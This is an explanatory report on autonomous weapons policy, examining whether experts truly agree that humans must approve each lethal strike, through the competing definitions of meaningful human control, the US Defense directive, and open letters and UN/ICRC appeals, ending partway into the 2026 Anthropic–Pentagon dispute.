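# Do experts agree that humans must stay in the loop for lethal autonomous targeting?

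## The claim that experts agree, and the terms needed to test it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. A drone whose pilot makes every decision to fire does not meet this definition, and some weapons that do use no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. People who follow the debate often hear that, although governments may still disagree, experts agree that a human must stay in the loop when a machine is about to kill.

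The claim of agreement comes in several versions. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control* (April 2018), Bonnie Docherty told delegates in Geneva that consensus had started to emerge, because "virtually all states" held that humans must keep control over the use of force. In March 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, an AI company in a legal dispute with the US government over military use of its models. According to The Decoder's summary, they argued that researchers widely recognise the technical concerns behind Anthropic's "red lines", one of which rules out autonomous lethal targeting. During the Geneva talks that ended in early September 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey wrote in an article for The Conversation, which Asia Times republished, that "most experts agree on the need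 to retain some level of meaningful human control".

These three statements make different claims, so they don't add up to one consensus. Docherty was counting governments. The employees were speaking for researchers, and they objected that present systems hallucinate, reach decisions their own builders cannot trace, and in this setting would make irreversible mistakes. Schwarz and Dorsey did write of experts, but "some level" of control could mean a great deal or rather little. None of these people asserts that a person must approve each strike, though readers thinking of the phrase "human in the loop" will probably read that requirement into all three statements. Experienced writers also conflate this requirement with human control. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Kenneth Roth explained the "human in the loop" as meaningful or effective "human control".

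### Approval, control and responsibility

"Humans must stay in the loop" can mean at least three things. The approval claim is that a human must approve each lethal strike. The control claim is that humans must control the use and effects of a weapon, whether or not they approve each strike. The responsibility claim is that humans, never machines, answer for the use of force.

Suppose a warship carries a gun that its crew can set to fire by itself on incoming missiles. A missile that appears over the horizon may leave the crew well under a minute to respond, so the captain switches the gun to automatic in dangerous waters. The captain limits it to objects that approach above a certain speed and from certain directions. An officer watches the display and can turn the gun off, and the captain is responsible if it hits the wrong target. Someone can believe that humans control this weapon and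 bear responsibility for it, but still think it absurd to require a person to approve each burst, since that would defeat the gun's purpose. That person can consistently accept the control and responsibility claims while rejecting the approval claim.

Defenders of the approval claim can fairly reply that it concerns lethal strikes, and nobody is aboard a missile. This reply works if the claim is narrowed to attacks that threaten people, but it still leaves difficult cases, such as a crewed attack boat or an airliner that the gun's radar mistakes for a missile.

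Some of the best-known advocates of restrictions take roughly this position. *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and any aimed at people rather than only at missiles or infrastructure. Gisel, speaking for the ICRC, stressed to reporters that the organisation was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026), and an ICRC advocacy paper made the same point that month (ICRC, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told an online consultation in May 2025 that "absolute human control is not required". None of these bodies, then, holds the approval claim for every weapon. For attacks on people, however, the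 ban they want comes close to it, because a person would have to select any human target.

The responsibility claim is weaker, and parties who agree on little else accept it. *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control* (2018), written for the ICRC and published by the World Economic Forum, holds that "the responsibility for decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans". Russia, which has opposed new binding rules, told the United Nations in December 2024 that it regards the human decision-maker as responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A government can accept this claim and still field a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon he no longer controls. Some scholars, however, define control in terms of responsibility. The book chapter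 *Meaningful human command* (2023) counts humans as in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with an AI. Under that definition, an expert who agrees that humans must be responsible has largely agreed that they must be in control, so anyone counting opinions would have to ask which definition each respondent had in mind.

Official promises to keep a human "in the loop" may not cover every weapon. In May 2026 the United States pledged to do so "in all cases", but the Arms Control Association records that this pledge covers the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It does not apply to a drone searching for tanks.

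### One attack from detection to impact

"The loop" is loose shorthand. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) describes it as a concept that generally stands for a decision-making process. A single attack by a loitering munition can illustrate what being in the loop means. This weapon flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself when it strikes.

People first decide which types of target the weapon may attack, such as armoured vehicles or radar stations, and set the area and perhaps a time limit. Someone then activates and launches it. Once the weapon is over the area, its sensors detect an object, its software compares the object with the stored target types, and the weapon selects the object if the match is good enough.

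Designs differ from this point on. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. It sends an image to an operator and circles until the operator says yes. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person watching it steps in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can step in during the engagement, perhaps because there is no radio link. Even with a link, the operator loses the chance to abort some time before impact, when the weapon is too close or too fast for an order to stop it.

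The academic literature uses much the same scheme, but *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) goes too far in describing out-of-the-loop machines as selecting targets and delivering force "without any human input or interaction". On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Schwarz and Dorsey, relying on the New York Times, report that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that an AI system chose the precise target on the approach, probably the propane tanks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Los Angeles Times that the weapon had no antenna for human piloting and carried a computer "with pretrained target categories". If these accounts are right, the human was out of the loop because nobody could intervene after launch, but people had still provided input by choosing the destination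 and training the target categories.

Humans set the limits and activate the weapon under all three arrangements. Much of the disagreement is about how far those early acts count as approval for a strike. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews explained. An officer who launches a loitering munition has therefore approved a class of possible attacks. One could argue that a strike needs no further approval, but the approval claim, as this report uses it, requires a decision about the particular attack.

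How much control an early decision gives someone over a later strike depends partly on the time between them. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) uses the example of an archer who senses the wind changing and shoots during a lull. She controls the arrow although she cannot touch it in flight, because so little can happen before it lands. Her control weakens as the interval grows and as more can change within it. A captain has nearly as much control over a gun that fires on a missile seconds after detecting it, at least if he switched the gun on recently, but a person who launches a munition that circles over a town for hours has far less control over what it strikes.

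In 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegates whether direct control is necessary or whether indirect control, including control before the weapon selects a target, can suffice in some situations. Human Rights Watch found this hard to answer in general. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, reads the main policy processes as calling for human judgment when a force deploys a weapon, or earlier. A commentary in JURIST, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), sets out a range from the ability to "cancel, suspend and modify attacks" to direct control "at all times", and favors the stricter end.

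All of these terms describe who can act and when, but not how well that person acts. An operator who approves every target without looking is in the loop by definition. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) raises this concern about software that recommends targets to human decision-makers in Gaza and Ukraine.

### The rules that any attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs each of these steps. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and never to target civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a different moment, or calling off the attack when something changes. These duties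 rest on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, as Opinio Juris notes, and they stay the same as technology changes, as the Center for a New American Security argued in April 2016 (CNAS (2016)). Proportionality is the hardest rule to apply because it weighs unlike things against each other, and Schwarz and Dorsey insist that this judgement remains qualitative even when a military tries to quantify it precisely. Lawyers can still disagree about when a person must make these judgements. One may hold that a person must judge afresh before each strike, and another that a careful commander can judge in advance for a small area and a short time, as the captain does with the gun.

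### Who the experts are, and what would count as consensus

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) conducts the Geneva talks. Despite the name, its members are state delegations, and delegates speak for their governments whatever they privately think. In their article, Schwarz and Dorsey use "the experts" to mean these delegates, who "are meeting again this week". A few lines later they write that "most experts agree", and in the next paragraph they take this as a sign of "a shared sense by states". A reader cannot tell whether they mean that specialists agree or that governments do.

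"Expert" may mean an AI researcher, a weapons engineer, a lawyer, a military officer or an ethicist, each of whom knows different things. A researcher can estimate how often an image classifier will mistake a tractor for a tank, but has no special authority on what proportionality means. An officer knows how much an operator can take in during a few seconds. Lawyers and software engineers told a House of Lords committee that AI cannot assess whether an attack is proportionate and probably never will be able to, Computer Weekly reported in *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. Their evidence combined a reading of the law with a forecast about software, and the two need separate support. In collective statements, the word can cover an even wider range of people. The signatories of the March 2026 brief included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and OpenAI's creative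 community lead, according to Newswav. They signed in a personal capacity, Fortune (2026) reported.

"Consensus" also has several meanings. In ordinary speech it suggests near-unanimity, with a few dissenters whom colleagues regard as eccentric. Often the evidence would support only a claim that a large majority agrees. If a quarter of the specialists in a field disagree, the field has a majority view, but the question is still in dispute. Diplomats use the word for a decision to which no state objects strongly enough to block it. Under the CCW, any single country can block an agreement, as an Associated Press report carried by WFTV explained in November 2026.

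The diplomatic sense can therefore mislead in both directions. In October 2026, 163 states, a large majority, backed a call in the UN General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons (Anews gives the figure), yet the CCW conference the following month did not reach consensus on negotiating binding rules. States may also all let a text pass while reading it differently. The GGE adopted a report on 4 September 2026, and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

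### Agreement about what

People who say that humans must stay in control may be answering different questions. For some, the question is moral. UN Secretary-General António Guterres holds that the decision to take life "must remain forever human", a view that does not depend on how good the machines are. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* adds that not all ethicists share his view, and mentions a roboticist who thinks such weapons would kill more discriminately than frightened soldiers.

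Whether existing law already requires human control is a separate question, and someone can have a firm view on it without sharing Guterres's moral position. States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters report in The Irish Times (2026), but Russia and the United States, among others, say that IHL is sufficient as it stands. The ICRC says that IHL restricts these weapons but doesn't settle every question.

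Another question is whether the technology works well enough. The employees' brief mostly addresses this question, since it refers to "today's frontier models". Someone could sign it in good conscience while expecting to drop the objection once the models improve. A decade ago CNAS warned that arguments for a ban make little sense if they rest on the current state of technology. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) tried to separate the technical question from the moral one by asking what role people would want humans to have in lethal decisions if they had all the technology they could imagine.

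Policy is a separate question because it depends on what other states will do and whether anyone could verify compliance with a rule. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins told the Los Angeles Times that the line to fully autonomous killing has "unfortunately" been crossed. He also thinks supporters of a ban have "basically lost that race" because governments rarely give up a weapon that has proved useful in battle.

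## What different definitions of human control require

People who argue that humans must keep control usually call for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from criticism of UK policy by Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons cause. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without human input. The note called this "entirely legal" so long as the system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and argued that the government needed to explain what it meant by "human control". Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude a reading so loose that every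 weapon is under human control because someone always sets some of a mission's parameters.

### A human decision for each attack

Article 36 wanted meaningful control over "individual attacks" and set three requirements for it. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

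This differs slightly from the approval claim, because "attack" is a legal term and one attack can include several targets. A commander who orders a column of tanks destroyed makes one decision, though the munitions may hit ten vehicles. Article 36 accepted this, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that would each need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

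Article 36 also thought approval was not enough. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for delegates in Geneva, it described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the situation. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The memo also discussed sensor-fused weapons such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell. A commander chooses an area shortly before firing, the weapon's sensors search it for something like the heat of a vehicle engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. Nobody approves the particular vehicle, and the sensors could match the warm engine of a tractor or a school bus. Article 36 still accepted that if the area is small and the time short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there and to apply the law, but it left governments to explain how small and how short these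 must be.

Heather Roff, a researcher then at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea for a Geneva meeting in April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
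- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They applied these elements to design and training before a war, to attacks during it, and to assigning responsibility afterwards. They allowed "another system" or process to intervene instead of a human where a system works faster than people can, and "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Their definition therefore doesn't require a human veto over every shot.

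Roff and Moyes were firmer about the decision to attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they inferred from this that humans must judge each attack individually, at the tactical level. In their view, a general who approves an operation does not control the attacks within it just by approving it, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

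They admitted, though, that the law leaves open how far apart the targets can be, or how long the shooting can last, before one attack becomes two. In a background paper by Moyes for the same meeting, Article 36 (2016) warned that autonomy could stretch the concept of an attack. If a force could describe a week's hunt across a province as a single attack, one approval at the start would satisfy the rule without protecting anyone. Moyes argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer time always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's own aims may change. This is a reason to keep both small, but it sets no limit on either.

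### Control as armed forces already exercise it

Two years earlier, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics, had proposed a much stricter definition at the 2014 Geneva meeting. It said a commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes since the planning stage. The person must also take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely incidental harm, and must have a way to abort it quickly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof quotes these conditions, which in effect require a person to approve the strike, in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016).

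Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons already in use and concluded that control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and operators are trained, to ensure effective control over its use. None of these requires operators to decide after the weapon has found its target or to be able to call the weapon back.

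The two authors objected to ICRAC's conditions because people have attacked without a live view of the target area at least since the catapult, and nobody can recall a rock after throwing it. The objection succeeds if the conditions are meant to define control over weapons in general. It is less persuasive if they apply only to autonomous weapons, since the person who throws a rock has already chosen whom to hit.

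In a statement to the April 2015 Geneva meeting, the primer's publisher, CNAS (2015), took no position on whether states should adopt meaningful human control, so citing the primer as an endorsement goes further than CNAS did. The statement explained that the primer's components describe how people control weapons that are not autonomous. According to the introduction to Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre had also led the Pentagon working group that drafted the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The primer and the directive both leave the timing of human judgement flexible, but because Scharre worked on both, they may not be independent expert opinions.

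### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), without mentioning a loop in either. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to whole systems of people and machines.

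Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Their tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in design or use who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a commander who wants to spare medical staff sends a weapon against a radar station, and an ambulance then parks beside the radar. If the weapon aborts its attack because of the ambulance, its behaviour tracks the commander's reasons. If it strikes because its software has no category for ambulances, tracking fails, even if the commander approved the strike a minute earlier. Tracing fails if nobody in the chain understood the weapon well enough to know how it would treat ambulances.

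Human approval of a strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for control on this account. Software that cannot respond to the reasons behind proportionality would fail the tracking condition if it operated alone, so a philosopher who accepts the account may want a person to approve most strikes today. The same philosopher could consistently drop that demand for a more capable system. It is also hard to see how a weapons inspector would test whether a system responds to moral reasons, a problem that doesn't arise with a rule about who must approve a strike.

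Tracing a strike to a responsible person does not make that person criminally liable. Crootof argues that international criminal law requires wilful action. A well-informed operator might deploy a well-tested weapon that behaves unexpectedly and causes what looks like a war crime. Investigators could identify who was supposedly in control, but they could not convict anyone because nobody acted wilfully.

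### Control over effects

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a December 2025 position paper, notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that forces are loosening these limits, and that swarms and AI in targeting will erode them further. An October 2025 ICRC draft has a section on the "context-specific human assessments" that international humanitarian law requires.

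The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". Under this test, the people responsible for an attack must be able to foresee what the weapon will do in that place and keep its effects within international humanitarian law (IHL). They might do so by supervising the weapon or by confining it to a small area, a short time or a narrow class of targets.

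The ICRC's argument about targets shows how an early human decision can partly replace a later one. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a warship remains a warship. A commander's early judgement about a warship is therefore more likely to hold until impact, so checking again before the strike adds less.

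A decision made in advance is much less reliable when the targets are people, which is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target them. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law (IHL), since soldiers can be wounded or surrender. The ICRC describes both this ban and its proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature as additions to existing law, so a lawyer can accept its reading of IHL without accepting either proposal.

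### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Its glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving this ambiguity in place, and the Arms Control Association also noted the missing explanation. US officials regard the flexibility as deliberate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani on a West Point blog, says that a system that defends against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

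The directive does not require a human in the loop, nor does it always require one on the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how such weapons can get approved. The definition expressly covers both weapons that an operator can override and others.

Most of the controls lie elsewhere. Weapons must go through realistic testing and legal review. They must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break it off or get more input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Two of them and a different third official must approve it before fielding.

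Some weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they select only materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, to materiel.

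The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons comes closest to the approval claim. It applies only if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too general. Human selection of targets therefore exempts a weapon from the senior review, but the directive does not require it for every weapon. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but they would have to go through the review.

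ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) reported that a Pentagon official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". That is broadly fair, though some details changed. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new. The 2023 text also omits a requirement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that designers ensure a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not start choosing its own targets if it lost communications. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a weapon intended to do this would have an autonomous mode and so fall outside the exemption.

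In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 waiver clause expressly preserved the legal review. The 2023 clause does not, but another paragraph still requires the military departments to have new weapons legally reviewed.

In May 2026, Mako and Al-Thani still treated the 2023 directive as US policy and mentioned no later revision. They described it as stricter than it is, saying that commanders and operators must retain the ability to "intervene in, and override system functions when necessary". The directive includes that ability only in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. Their reading has some basis, since the directive incorporates the department's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. But being able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon gives a person much less control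 than having a say over each strike.

### Where approval fits

| Standard | Who must control what | When | Must a person approve each strike? | Is approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | Commander or operator, over the particular attack | From planning until the last chance to abort | In effect, yes | No, it also takes awareness and time to deliberate |
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | Planners and operators, over each legal attack | Mainly before and during the attack | No, one decision can cover several targets | No, it also takes information and accountability |
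| Horowitz and Scharre | Operators, over the use of the weapon | At the decision to use it, after testing and training | No | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | People who design and use the system, over its behaviour | Throughout design and use | No | No |
| ICRC | Those responsible for the attack, over its effects | Before launch, and during use where needed | Not for objects; a human must select any human target | No |
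| Department of Defense | Commanders and operators, over the use of force; senior officials, over which weapons enter service | Development, fielding and use | No | No |

Only ICRAC's conditions make human approval of each strike a general requirement. A specialist could endorse any of the other standards and still reject that requirement, at least for weapons aimed at objects. Human approval of every strike would not be enough on its own to meet any of the standards.

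### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The answers also depend on which weapons people have in mind. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook attributes much of the disagreement over these weapons to unstated differences over what "autonomous" means. Professor Christian Enemark told the UK Parliament in written evidence that problems of terminology had often hindered progress in Geneva.

In 2013, Lord Astor defined fully autonomous systems narrowly, as those that rely on artificial intelligence to make "high-level decisions" from very complex inputs, with results that people might not be able to predict in detail. A ship's gun that fires on anything fast and incoming would not qualify, so a government that used this definition could renounce autonomous weapons and still keep the gun.

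A functional definition classifies a weapon only by what it does. The Pentagon's definition is functional, and so is Crootof's, which covers any weapon that can independently select and engage targets based on gathered information and preprogrammed constraints. The gun qualifies, however simple its software. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet deployed "fully autonomous" weapons, while Crootof wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons were already in use. They may have agreed on the facts and differed only in their definitions.

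The choice of definition changes what it means to require human approval. Under a functional definition, a weapon that can never fire without approval isn't autonomous, so requiring approval for every strike would rule out all autonomous weapons, including interceptors. Someone using the narrow definition can insist that a human approve every attack by an autonomous weapon and still accept the gun, which it doesn't count as autonomous. Two engineers who agree about every weapon in service could therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons are ever acceptable.

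Some campaigners define autonomous weapons by the absence of human control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Article 36 proposed a similar working definition and openly recommended it as a way to steer the talks in "a productive normative direction". It may well do that, but it is a poor way to find out what people think, because anyone who believes that some human control is necessary must then oppose autonomous weapons by definition, whatever they think of the ship's gun.

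### Is the standard too vague?

Crootof wrote in 2016 that any consensus among states and the supporters and sceptics of a ban rested on the idea of meaningful human control, but there was no agreement on what that required. One state might take it to mean informed approval of each action, another the ability to veto, and a third might think the original programming was enough. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that the phrase had appeal and added that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

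Definitions differ partly because people shortened the original phrase. Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping "over individual attacks", so some readers took the control to be over the weapon system and others over its critical functions. A more detailed definition may not end the disagreement. Crootof expects that states which adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components would argue about "sufficient information" instead of "meaningful".

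Moyes thought that critics who focused on the word "meaningful" had missed the point. He argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what control must include, and he offered "meaningful" as a way to start that work. His reply is partly fair, and it applies equally to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". But it implies that "meaningful human control" had no settled meaning when so many people endorsed it.

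Crootof goes further and considers the imprecision an advantage. States often find it easier to agree first on a general principle, such as a right to life, and argue later about what it covers. The law already has open standards for new weapons, prohibiting those that are indiscriminate by nature and those that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules exclude extreme cases but leave room for good-faith disagreement about less clear ones. Meaningful human control could work the same way. States would apply it when reviewing the legality of new weapons, and their decisions would gradually clarify what it means.

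Her example also shows the limits of this process. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which deactivate themselves, were not. An open standard did not settle that dispute. Practice can also give a standard content only if others can see it, and Article 36 complained in 2013 that the UK did not publish its weapon reviews.

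Crootof argues that states should not define human control in a way that overrides the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. She imagines a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. ICRAC's conditions might favour the bomber because its pilot can watch the target and turn back, but the munition may be safer for both the attacking force and nearby civilians. She would reject any definition that increased human control by exposing soldiers and civilians to greater risk.

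## Open letters, pledges and institutional statements

People now often cite the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) as proof that experts agree. AI and robotics researchers released it in July 2015 at the opening of an AI conference. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, hosts the letter and manages the signatures. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" two years earlier.

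### What the 2015 signatories asked for

The signatories used the usual definition of autonomous weapons. Their example was an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria, and they excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. They demanded a ban only on offensive weapons but did not define "offensive." A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would presumably be allowed. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a loitering munition that an army uses against tanks advancing on its own capital, since an invader could use the same munition.

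The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" may narrow the ban further, or it may only describe how the signatories saw all such weapons. One signatory may have wanted to ban every offensive weapon that picks its own targets, while another may have wanted to ban only those that nobody supervises or confines. Both would agree that humans must keep control, at least of offensive weapons, but neither has asked for a person to approve each strike.

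The signatories' main reasons were strategic. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap, reach the black market and prove useful for assassinations and ethnic cleansing. A researcher could have signed because they feared an arms race, without objecting in principle to a machine choosing a target.

According to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by 15 January 2016, along with more than 17,000 other people, so researchers made up about 15 per cent of signatories at most. The total had reached 34,378 by May 2026, but most of those signatories are probably from outside the field, so the figure is not a count of experts. The letter also states that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", but offers no survey to support this. Even if it is true, a researcher who does not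 want to build such weapons may not think that the law should forbid them.

### The founders' letter and the pledge

The next letter, from August 2017, was much vaguer. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) contains neither the word "ban" nor any demand for human control. According to a press release from the University of New South Wales, however, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries were urging the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In the letter, the founders welcomed the new Group of Governmental Experts and offered it technical advice. They asked states to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons, and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

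Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the press release. It also described the signatories as "roboticists and AI researchers", although they had signed as company founders. Some were eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Only one signatory is listed with a military background: Junyang Woon, a former naval warfare operations officer in Singapore. The founders worried that wars would move faster than people can comprehend, which suggests some sympathy for the control claim, but they endorsed none of the three claims outright.

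The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) comes closest to the approval claim. Its signatories believe that nobody should delegate "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. They call for strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. They also argue that machines should not make life-taking decisions for which other people, or nobody, will be culpable, which supports the responsibility claim.

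When the Future of Life Institute (2018) launched its pledge, it announced that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures. The early signatories included Google DeepMind and University College London, but also a British member of parliament, so this list, too, is not limited to specialists.

The pledge does not specify what counts as delegating the decision. An officer who sends a loitering munition over a small area containing only enemy troops might say that he made the decision and the munition carried it out. Most signatories would probably reject that defence, because the pledge defines the weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention.

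The three documents are also not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute hosts all three. The computer scientist Toby Walsh handled press enquiries for the first, was a key organiser of the second and signed the third. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed both the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge. Adding up the signature totals would therefore count some people more than once.

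### The UN and Red Cross appeals

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric have twice jointly appealed to states. In their October 2023 *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they wrote that "human control must be retained in life and death decisions" and asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on targets, places, duration and scale of force, as well as effective human supervision and the ability to step in and switch the weapon off.

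Those limits would make little sense if a person had to approve every strike by every weapon. The two leaders were stricter about people as targets. They called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line, and said that international law should prohibit machines with the power and discretion to take lives "without human involvement". They come close to making the approval claim for human targets, but make only the control claim for other targets.

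On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing that line. They urged states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and named the CCW's November review conference as the clearest opportunity.

The appeals carry the authority of two institutions, one of which has deep expertise in the law of war. They add less evidence about what AI specialists think, because both cite scientists' alarm as a reason for states to act. In 2026 the two leaders argued that states cannot remain passive "when the architects of this technology are calling for limits". Treating the appeals as further proof that scientists agree, in addition to the scientists' own letters, counts the same evidence twice.

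### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2026 two AI companies had to put their positions on autonomous weapons into contract terms. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department rejected the exceptions.

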